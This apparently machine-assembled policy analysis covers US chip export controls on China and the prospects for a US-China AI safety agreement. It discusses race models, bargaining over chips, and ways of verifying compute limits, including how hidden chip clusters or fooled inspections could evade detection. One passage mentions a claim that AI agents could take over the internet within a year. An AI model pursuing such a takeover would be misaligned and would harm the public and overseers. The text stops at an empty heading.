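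In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for keeping the restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment but also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's help, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call to slow down, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Several of the companies that would have to use the US lead for safety have therefore said they are willing to do so.

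President Trump refused in September to slow AI development on the grounds that America was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he had said earlier that month that "whoever wins AI wins". A president can evidently treat a lead as a reason to keep going, and this is the most serious objection to Anthropic's argument.

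Some people in the industry never meant to use the lead for negotiation. Mallaby recalls that the head of a major American lab told him, two or three years ago, that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because by then AI would be improving itself and the contest would be over. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls partly to a similar belief in government that the first country to build human-level AI would dominate permanently. McGuire says officials wanted as large a lead as possible, and denies that the policy depended on the race having an end point.

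Defenders of the lead argument can answer that a lead makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, and that a later president might decide differently. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted in September that AI needed some guardrails but didn't want America to lose its edge. This fits Anthropic's claim that close competition discourages regulation. But the United States was already months ahead when he said it, so it is unclear how large a lead would be enough. Amodei has since repeated his appeal to Congress, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

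### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when a lead makes an AI race safer. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

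A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without losing the race.

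With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 (the lead divided by enmity) and the chance of disaster is 50%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the safety level to 1, which removes the danger. But if the policy that doubles the lead also doubles enmity to 0.8, the chance of disaster is 50% again. Defenders of the chip controls expect them mainly to increase the lead, while critics expect them mainly to increase enmity.

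Under this formula, the effect of the controls also depends on who is in second place. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that the strongest pressure on American AI companies since ChatGPT seems to have come from each other. If the company in second place is also American, slowing China doesn't change Δ. The controls would help only after the American companies had slowed down together, by agreement or by law, because a Chinese company would then be the nearest rival still racing. Anthropic's argument for a national lead therefore depends on the domestic regulation that Amodei has so far failed to get.

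Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, doubts that a large American lead would be safer and cites this model. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams, and it applies when each team knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, a larger lead makes the winner safer in the model. Real companies are probably closer to the public case, since they release models that others can test, although they keep their newest ones to themselves. Ding's argument that tighter controls would undermine cooperation is stronger. In the model, that would mean higher enmity. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should admit that they would make cooperation harder.

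More information usually makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of e = 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if both know both. A team that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. With five teams that all know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The exception is when enmity is low and skimping on safety gains a lot of speed. The race can then be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

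This is a reason for the two governments to exchange testing methods before results, since results would show how close the rivals are. But the model is very simple. It has a single finish line, and every team picks its safety level once. If AI spreads gradually and second place is still worth having, companies have less reason to take risks with safety than the model implies.

### How much trust Beijing needs

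The consultant Paul Triolo thinks Anthropic overlooks the diplomatic damage. The news site Domino Theory quotes him complaining that Anthropic never explains how the two countries could hold deeper safety talks under tighter controls. He adds that talks become harder when an American company publicly attributes China's progress to theft and loopholes.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay partly supports him. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS. Yet less than two weeks later Xi and Trump took a modest step, agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents. An agreement that required China to give something up would need more trust.

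A simple inequality separates the effects that McGuire and Triolo have in mind. Let p be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will keep its word, A the value to Beijing of an agreement that Washington keeps, and R the value of having no agreement. If being cheated is worth 0, Beijing accepts when p × A is greater than R. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Situation | p | A | R | p × A | Beijing |
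|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls | 0.85 | 60 | 50 | 51 | accepts |
| Tighter controls, trust falls somewhat | 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 36 | accepts |
| Tighter controls, trust falls a lot | 0.45 | 60 | 30 | 27 | refuses |

Under the present controls, Beijing accepts an agreement only if p is above 50/60, or about 0.83. Tighter controls lower R, its payoff without an agreement, from 50 to 30, so p only has to be above 0.5, which is much less trust than before. But if p falls to 0.45, Beijing refuses, even though it is worse off without an agreement than it was under the present controls.

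With A fixed, tightening makes an offer more attractive only if it reduces R by a larger proportion than it reduces p. McGuire expects that it would, while Triolo and Ding fear the reverse. Nobody has measured either quantity. Chinese companies' complaints about lost compute suggest the controls do lower R, but Beijing's refusal to let in most H200s suggests its leaders expect to manage without American chips in the long run. Beijing also has reasons unrelated to chips for doubting Washington's word.

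A may change too, because a cap that froze China two years behind would be worth less to Beijing than one that froze it a few months behind. If A fell from 60 to 45 while R fell to 30, Beijing would accept only if p were above 0.67, so it would refuse at 0.6. McGuire partly avoids this problem by also proposing limits on American AI, which would be worth more to Beijing as it became more afraid of American models.

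Washington must also accept the agreement, and a longer lead makes it more willing to go without one. If an agreement is worth 60 to Washington provided China keeps it, and Washington thinks the chance of that is 0.7, the expected value is 42. Washington accepts if its own R is 40 but refuses if a longer lead has raised R to 45. Maximum pressure could therefore persuade Beijing to accept an agreement that Washington no longer wants. McGuire's best reply is that some dangers don't shrink as the lead grows. A terrorist with a Chinese model that can design a biological weapon threatens Americans however far ahead American models are, and McGuire accepts that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation.

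### Trading chips for a safety pact

Mallaby told The Wire China that he had defended the controls in the Washington Post in January 2023, when it seemed plausible that they would keep China from building leading AI. After a trip to China, he argued in the New York Times that they had failed. He now calls them "an act of aggression" and, according to Domino Theory, thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a pact on AI safety.

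Mallaby set out his reasoning in a debate with McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He argued that American officials in 2022 had to choose whether to treat China or the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main danger, because a China cut off from chips wouldn't help police everyone else. McGuire answered that officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but decided against it because they believed that they could keep a lasting advantage and that Beijing wouldn't cooperate in good faith. His answer is rare evidence that some of the people behind the controls weighed the possible harm to cooperation beforehand.

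Mallaby's pact would restrict powerful open models. Users can strip out a model's safeguards, and nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. By contrast, Mallaby says, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off hackers who were using their models in a large attack in Mexico. An American ban would achieve little on its own, because the best open models are Chinese. He thinks that if both countries agreed, they could impose the same rule on everyone else, since other countries depend on them for AI.

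His precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they didn't use it to build a bomb. The two AI powers would similarly supply AI to other countries if those countries used it safely.

McGuire agrees that open models are a danger but objects to giving China chips in return for restricting these models. He argues that no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so Beijing should restrict the models in its own interest. He notes that China didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Above all, he fears China would use the chips to become stronger and then break its promise.

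Self-interest alone might not persuade Beijing to restrict open models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains that Chinese companies release almost all their models openly to spread them at home and abroad. Beijing would be giving up a commercial strategy and might well want something in return, although Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private. Washington would also have to change its policy, because the Trump administration officially encourages open models. McGuire warns that restricting them raises free-speech problems under the US Constitution.

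The risk that China breaks its promise is harder to address. A delivered chip works for years, but China could start releasing open models again the next day. McGuire's discussion of cloud computing includes one way to reduce this risk, which is to have Chinese companies use only American data centres, so that the United States could cut them off at once. But that power would also make the offer less attractive to Beijing, which already worries about depending on American suppliers.

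Washington would also have to offer something Beijing wants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Beijing can limit the use of American chips through its own import rules, so permission to buy finished chips may be worth little. Relaxing the controls on memory might be worth more. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* reports that Beijing was asking Washington to do this in September 2025, while Chinese companies publicly boasted about their own processors. Transformer suspects the boasting was a tactic to get better chips.

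Memory and equipment would also do more than finished chips to help China become independent, leaving Washington with less to offer or withhold later. Less sensitive items might make better concessions. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* argues that the controls have spread from a narrow set of technologies to large parts of the chip industry, so Washington may be able to give up some of them without losing much.

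People who favour a trade also disagree with McGuire about timing. McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more each year as leading models need more chips. If so, Washington should wait before trading. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that the controls will lose value because better methods let developers do more with less hardware and smuggling continues, in which case Washington could get more in return by trading now.

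### What issue linkage gains and risks

Mallaby's proposal is a form of issue linkage, which can make an agreement possible when each side cares more about a different issue. Suppose that relaxing a chip rule harms Washington by 10 units and benefits Beijing by 25, while restricting open models harms Beijing by 15 and benefits Washington by 20. Neither government would take its step alone, but if both do, each has a net gain of 10.

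Trading the controls for a safety agreement would give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures that it might otherwise take without getting anything in return. A dispute over chips could also end the safety agreement. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) adds that safety takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and doubts that a government would do this properly if it saw the work as a concession to a rival.

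His objection has less force for actions that others can observe. Others can see whether a company has released a model for download, so a government's enthusiasm hardly matters to a ban on such releases. It matters more to a programme to find dangerous abilities in new models, because officials who don't care about the results can easily run weak tests. Trading chips for a ban is therefore more plausible than trading them for good research.

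### Promising not to bring the controls back

Even a bargain that benefits both governments can fail if one of them can't make its promise believable. Suppose Washington relaxes the controls and Beijing, in return, reveals where its largest data centres are. Washington could then restore the controls and still have the information. A Chinese negotiator who foresees this will demand more in advance or refuse, which means a low p in the inequality.

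Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 give that negotiator good reason to worry. McGuire calls the Trump administration's policy incoherent, and Chatham House describes recent American policy as "inconsistent and mercurial". The reversals make both offers to loosen the controls and threats to tighten them less credible.

A president also can't promise what Congress will do. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip licences, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. Both chambers would have 30 days to review a licence, and licences for chips more powerful than the H200 would be refused automatically. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed the complaint that the bill would limit the president's ability to use the controls strategically. The complaint has merit, because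 a president can't credibly offer chips that Congress might block.

Congress could also strengthen a promise by writing a chips-for-safety bargain into law, so that a later president couldn't cancel it simply by telling BIS to issue a new rule. For now, the politics are against such a law. Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September to press Trump on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

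Negotiators could instead divide the exchange into small steps. Washington might license 20,000 chips a month as long as China kept its side of the bargain. If either government stopped, the other would have lost about a month's worth of concessions and could stop too. The trade truce already works a little like this, because the two governments extend it for short periods.

But instalments protect only against breaches that the agreement names. Beijing objected when BIS issued its remote-access rule during the truce. A safety agreement would have to specify which new chip rules count as a breach, which would be difficult while Washington hasn't decided what the controls are for. The Institute for Security and Technology calls their intended end state a fundamental uncertainty, and Chinese negotiators can't know what would get the controls lifted until American officials decide.

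### Chip access for money and minerals

Washington has already traded chip access, though not for safety. It asked for a share of the revenue from the H20 and set a tariff on the H200. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value". If Chinese companies had received all the H200s they ordered, worth about $54 billion, the tariff would have raised about $13.5 billion. In the 2025 truce, Washington also traded a suspension of its wider blacklist for a suspension of Beijing's new rare-earth rules.

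American officials who reject Mallaby's idea therefore can't easily say that security controls are never negotiable. The Business Times opinion article *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the US and China can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both see AI as decisive for their relative power. The H200 sales count against this claim, since the chips would have increased China's AI capability. But Washington continued to bar Nvidia's newest chips, so officials may be willing to trade only what they consider second-best.

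These sales also affect the chances of a safety agreement. In the earlier case, p is 0.85, A is 60 and R is 50, and Beijing just accepts. If Washington sells chips without asking for anything on safety, it improves China's position without an agreement, which raises R. If R rises to 55, Beijing refuses, because p × A is still 51. The sale would also have to raise p above 0.92 for Beijing to accept. If Washington instead offers the chips as part of the agreement, they increase A. With A at 90 and R still at 50, Beijing accepts even when p is only 0.6.

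Beijing can also use rare earths to get American restrictions suspended, which makes it less likely to accept limits on its own models in exchange for chips. Selling chips for money instead might make Washington's promise to keep allowing sales more believable, because a government that earns billions from them has a financial reason to let them continue.

### What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

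*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes two groups of American companies lobbying on opposite sides. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued at $50 billion a year. He says the restrictions haven't slowed China, and he has dismissed AI risks as overblown. Nvidia also opposed a proposal to make chip companies serve American buyers before foreign ones, which Congress dropped from its annual defence bill. However, Nvidia isn't really an ally of Mallaby, because a safety condition would only make its sales less certain.

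Anthropic competes with Chinese developers whose models are often cheaper, so it would benefit if they had fewer chips. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Tarun Chhabra had earlier led the American delegation to the Geneva talks, so a Chinese official who met him there to discuss AI safety could later watch him argue for tighter controls on behalf of an American AI company.

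A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai advises readers of one of Amodei's policy essays to keep Anthropic's commercial role in mind. Sacks goes further and accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", that is, of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. It loses customers by refusing to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese organisations, and the rules Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic too. A company can also be right about a policy it profits from. Still, Anthropic's interests are a reason to check its estimates against those of others. It predicts that tighter controls would produce a lead of up to 24 months. McGuire, who doesn't work for an AI company, gives almost the same figure, but both are forecasts.

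### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and exchange information, without either side making concessions in return. They reason that some dangers threaten both countries whoever is ahead, and that each government will want to reduce them out of self-interest. The dangers they list are hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would explain how they test models for these dangers and how they keep models under control.

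MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls from these meetings, along with pressure on China to stop releasing open models and Chinese requests for access to American models. Amodei had already refused one such request, from a Chinese think tank that wanted to use Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander specifically reject giving China better chips in return for restricting its open models, which is close to what Mallaby proposes. They also think McGuire's limits on AI, and even Triolo's suggested "red lines" for crises, are too ambitious for the next stage.

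McGuire agrees that safety talks should leave out export controls, but he wants to tighten the controls at the same time to change what Beijing will accept. MacCarthy and Schonander take no position on how strict the controls should be, but they insist that Washington shouldn't use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

Their example of success is the 2024 Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already wanted that policy for its own reasons, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. When a step is worth taking even if the other side does nothing, p no longer matters in the inequality, and a government can take the step without trusting the other side.

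Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep competing and make its own systems safer regardless of what the other did. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, but not if it mainly added capability. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models.

Sheehan wants the talks to give each side confidence that the other understands the risks, even if neither trusts the other's intentions. American experts can't tell whether a Chinese official is sincere about a risk, but they can usually find out in a few hours of technical questions whether anyone has worked on it. Without that contact, each government may assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win. His argument is compatible with the race model's warning about information, because that warning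 concerns knowledge of who is ahead. Evidence that a rival takes precautions could calm a race, even though the race could speed up if a government learned that its rival had almost caught up.

The main objection to parallel action is that it works only for precautions a country would take alone. Testing a model protects the country that does it, but a country that slows down loses its position unless its rivals slow down too, so the governments would need to make promises to each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to start discussing the pace of AI development in September despite their lack of trust. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, and MacCarthy and Schonander would allow red lines and release restrictions later, once the experts had built some confidence. If Amodei is right that AI agents could be able to take over the internet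 within six to 12 months, building confidence first may be too slow.

Beijing may also refuse to leave chips out of safety talks. Its officials raised them in Geneva, and in 2026 the two governments moved AI into the trade talks, where negotiators normally link one issue to another. But the governments agreed on the incident channel at the September summit with chip controls off the agenda, so keeping the issues separate has worked at least once. It has not yet led to the exchange of testing methods that supporters of this approach want most.

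Washington could combine parts of these strategies. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation", in which the United States uses its temporary lead to shape international norms without rushing to exploit it. Washington could, for example, begin with talks that exclude chips, then offer chips later in return for an agreement on limits. But until then it would have to stop trading access to chips for concessions on tariffs and rare earths.

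## How the controls affect the verification of an AI agreement

To check compliance with a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has, where they are, and what they are used for. The export controls have given the United States practice in tracking chips, but also given Chinese companies reasons to hide theirs.

The two governments have never publicly negotiated such a limit, but researchers have drafted several. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades.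 They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, but the draft is useful because it gives exact numbers.

### What the draft would limit and inspect

The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval. Developers also may not add more than 10^23 operations of training to an existing model, because people have downloaded many such models and nobody can recall them.

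The draft covers any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would affect few hobbyists. Verification would work like this:

- Within 120 days, each country moves its covered clusters into declared facilities and submits a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Each country gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the transfer. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.
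- Inspectors monitor the facilities continuously, in person and with cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. They can rerun reported work to see whether the results match. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.
- A developer planning a run above 10^22 operations shows inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
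- A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. If the request succeeds, the host must open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The last step, a challenge inspection, has a serious weakness because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. An inspection needs the consent of every member of the coalition's executive council, and at first those two countries would be the only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

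The draft would also replace much of the present export policy. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so Nvidia could sell to China again, while sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment, even within a member country, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The United States could therefore keep blocking China's purchases of the best machines, but China could also block purchases by American factories.

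### How long a hidden stock of chips would need

If a country left 1,000 H100s out of its register, those chips would pass the approval threshold in seven hours and the banned level in 29 days. This assumes that they run at 40% of the draft's rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second, which gives 990 trillion × 0.4 × 1,000 × 86,400, or about 3.4 × 10^22, operations a day. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 chips into China by the end of 2025.

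Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of ideas for enforcing an AI agreement, including one with a ban at 10^25 operations and two with a ban at 10^27. At 40% use, a hidden cluster would reach the different limits in these times:

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
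| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The size of the cluster also determines whether anyone can find it from outside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and none below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to conceal.

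Exceeding a limit of 10^27 would therefore take months on a cluster that satellites could probably find. If the limit were 10^24, a cluster too small for satellites to recognise could exceed it in a month, so even a little smuggling would matter.

A high limit would not stay adequate for long, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, but compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

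### Where the controls help inspectors

The narrow supply chain that makes export controls possible would also help inspectors, who could record each new chip at a few factories before it shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for now, because nobody could build a secret factory capable of making leading AI chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

Sales records can help verifiers account for chips that already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, but it is far too high to rule out a cluster of 1,000 chips.

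Officials can also use export enforcement to try out inspection methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten methods that could be in use within about a year and argues that testing them on exports would prepare governments for an AI agreement.

One method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow response proves little, because the owner can add delay. Ordinary internet connections are slower than the physical limit, but if officials assume these slower speeds when they calculate distance,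 a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip appear closer. The method also can't locate a chip that is unplugged in a warehouse.

Another method is to pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 5% of a company's chips had gone to China, 60 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips, since 1 − 0.95^60 is about 0.95. If only 0.1% had gone, a 95% chance would require about 3,000 requests. Random requests are therefore much better at exposing large-scale smuggling than at finding a few missing chips.

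Inspectors can also learn from smuggling cases what to look for. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe allegations that the men filled a data centre with dummy servers carrying genuine-looking labels, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. A treaty inspector who knew of this case would switch the servers on to check that they were real.

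However, export officials are looking for much larger quantities of chips than a strict agreement would allow. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its licence threshold at 757 H100s, which is 47 times the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring. That many chips could break the agreement's training limit in 39 days. The controls also give Americans practice only in inspecting others, while an agreement with China would bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

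### Hidden purchases and Chinese-made chips

If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, Nvidia's records would show roughly how many they had. Because of the controls, many companies have bought chips through smugglers and shell companies instead, and the original seller's records often end with the first buyer.

Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to register them, because American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the chips' suppliers. The draft agreement adds to this risk by requiring its technical staff to pass everything they receive, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. An amnesty for declared chips would help, as would a ban on using the register in export cases. Both would require American officials to forgive smuggling that they have spent years trying to stop.

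Beijing could use its own police and electricity records to find many undeclared chips. But Washington would still have to judge whether Beijing had really looked or had hidden some of the chips itself.

Chips made in China leave no sales records abroad. The Institute for Progress's high and low estimates of Huawei's 2026 production differ by the equivalent of about 330,000 H100s. If Beijing declared a number near the low estimate, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was true.

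China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so this difficulty would have arisen to some extent without the controls. It is manageable if Beijing cooperates, because advanced chip factories are few and very large. Inspectors could count each new chip as it leaves the factory. For chips made before inspections began, they would have to rely on Chinese factory records, with no foreign supplier's records to check them against. Beijing already has the same problem with US chips, since it can't see the records of Nvidia or TSMC.

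### The dispute over back doors in the H20

In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In mid-July, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it could sell the H20 to China again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over what it called back-door security risks in the H20.

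The regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It added that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected proposals to add such features. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read users' messages, and researchers found flaws in it. Reber distinguished a kill switch from phone-finding software, which the owner chooses to use.

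The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door, and the bill it was worried about had not passed. The regulator may have had other motives. The summons helped Huawei by discouraging purchases of the H20. The Financial Times also later reported that Chinese officials had acted partly because remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had insulted them. Lutnick had said that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips, to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

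The concern still had some basis, because American researchers and politicians were proposing to track chips, and some had proposed switching them off remotely. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Beijing could reasonably wonder what Washington might require Nvidia to add later.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

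The bill has since become less strict about location and come much closer to passing. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes US House committee") reports that this version doesn't require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reveal smuggling. Location messages are one option, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" on-site audits would also qualify. Rehman objects that a data centre could move incriminating equipment before an audit if it knew the date, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice.

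The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

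Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last congressional leader whose approval the Chip Security Act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act isn't law yet, but it probably will be soon, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

Nvidia has already started to require tracking. *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* (Outlook Business) reported that the company had presented its location software as optional and "not as a 'kill switch'". On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (businesses that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it already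 monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nothing suggests that the software can switch off a chip, but the change gives Chinese officials an example of an optional American feature becoming compulsory under political pressure.

### Why a tool for enforcing a ban is hard to reuse

Fleet Intelligence reports where a chip is, which treaty inspectors would also want to know. It is an on-chip mechanism because it relies on features built into the chip to prove the chip's identity. According to Nvidia, the software sends its measurements to a cloud service, and another Nvidia service confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. A Chinese inspector would therefore depend on evidence from an American company, which must obey American law.

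Export officials want to know whether a chip is in China so that they can punish the seller or cut off the buyer. Treaty inspectors would accept that the chip is in China and check whether it is in a declared building and doing permitted work. If both get their information from the same device, the owner can't know which purpose the information will serve. An owner who fears punishment can refuse to install tracking software. Scher and colleagues give this risk of refusal as one reason not to rely on software updates to track chips.

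An agreement would also have to apply to both countries. The Pentagon would hardly accept a monitoring service run by Huawei in its data centres, and Beijing has the same objection to one run by Nvidia. Methods for storing secret keys, detecting tampering and measuring delays don't depend on who runs the system, so money that Washington spends on enforcing the controls could still help an agreement later. But the two governments would have to redesign the parts that decide who receives the data and who can change the software.

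### When inspection reveals too much

Distrust of Nvidia is one case of a more general problem with arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, asks why countries so often pay for arms races that leave both sides worse off. It argues that inspection has to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that either side becomes easier to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

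Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to open its military sites to prove it had given up its banned weapons, but what inspectors learned could also help the United States choose targets. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, shortly after the inspectors left.

An AI agreement would involve the same trade-off. A register of data centres could also be used to choose targets for bombing, hacking or sanctions. Counting chips would reveal how much computing power a country could use in a war. Monitoring what the chips do could expose military work or the design of a company's best model.

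The chip controls make an agreement harder to verify in two ways. They lead to hidden purchases, so American inspectors would have to see more of China before they could be confident that it had declared everything. China can also safely show less, because Washington could use what it learned to tighten the controls. Suppose that, without the controls, inspectors would need to visit 50 sites and Beijing would tolerate 60 visits. An agreement would be possible, but not if the controls raised the number needed to 70 and lowered the number Beijing would tolerate to 40.

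The narrow supply chain, by contrast, makes verification easier, because inspectors who have counted chips at the factory need to search fewer buildings. Whether this outweighs the difficulties the controls create would depend on how many chips were already unaccounted for when the agreement began, and on whether Washington promised not to use inspection data for export enforcement.

### Designs that need less trust

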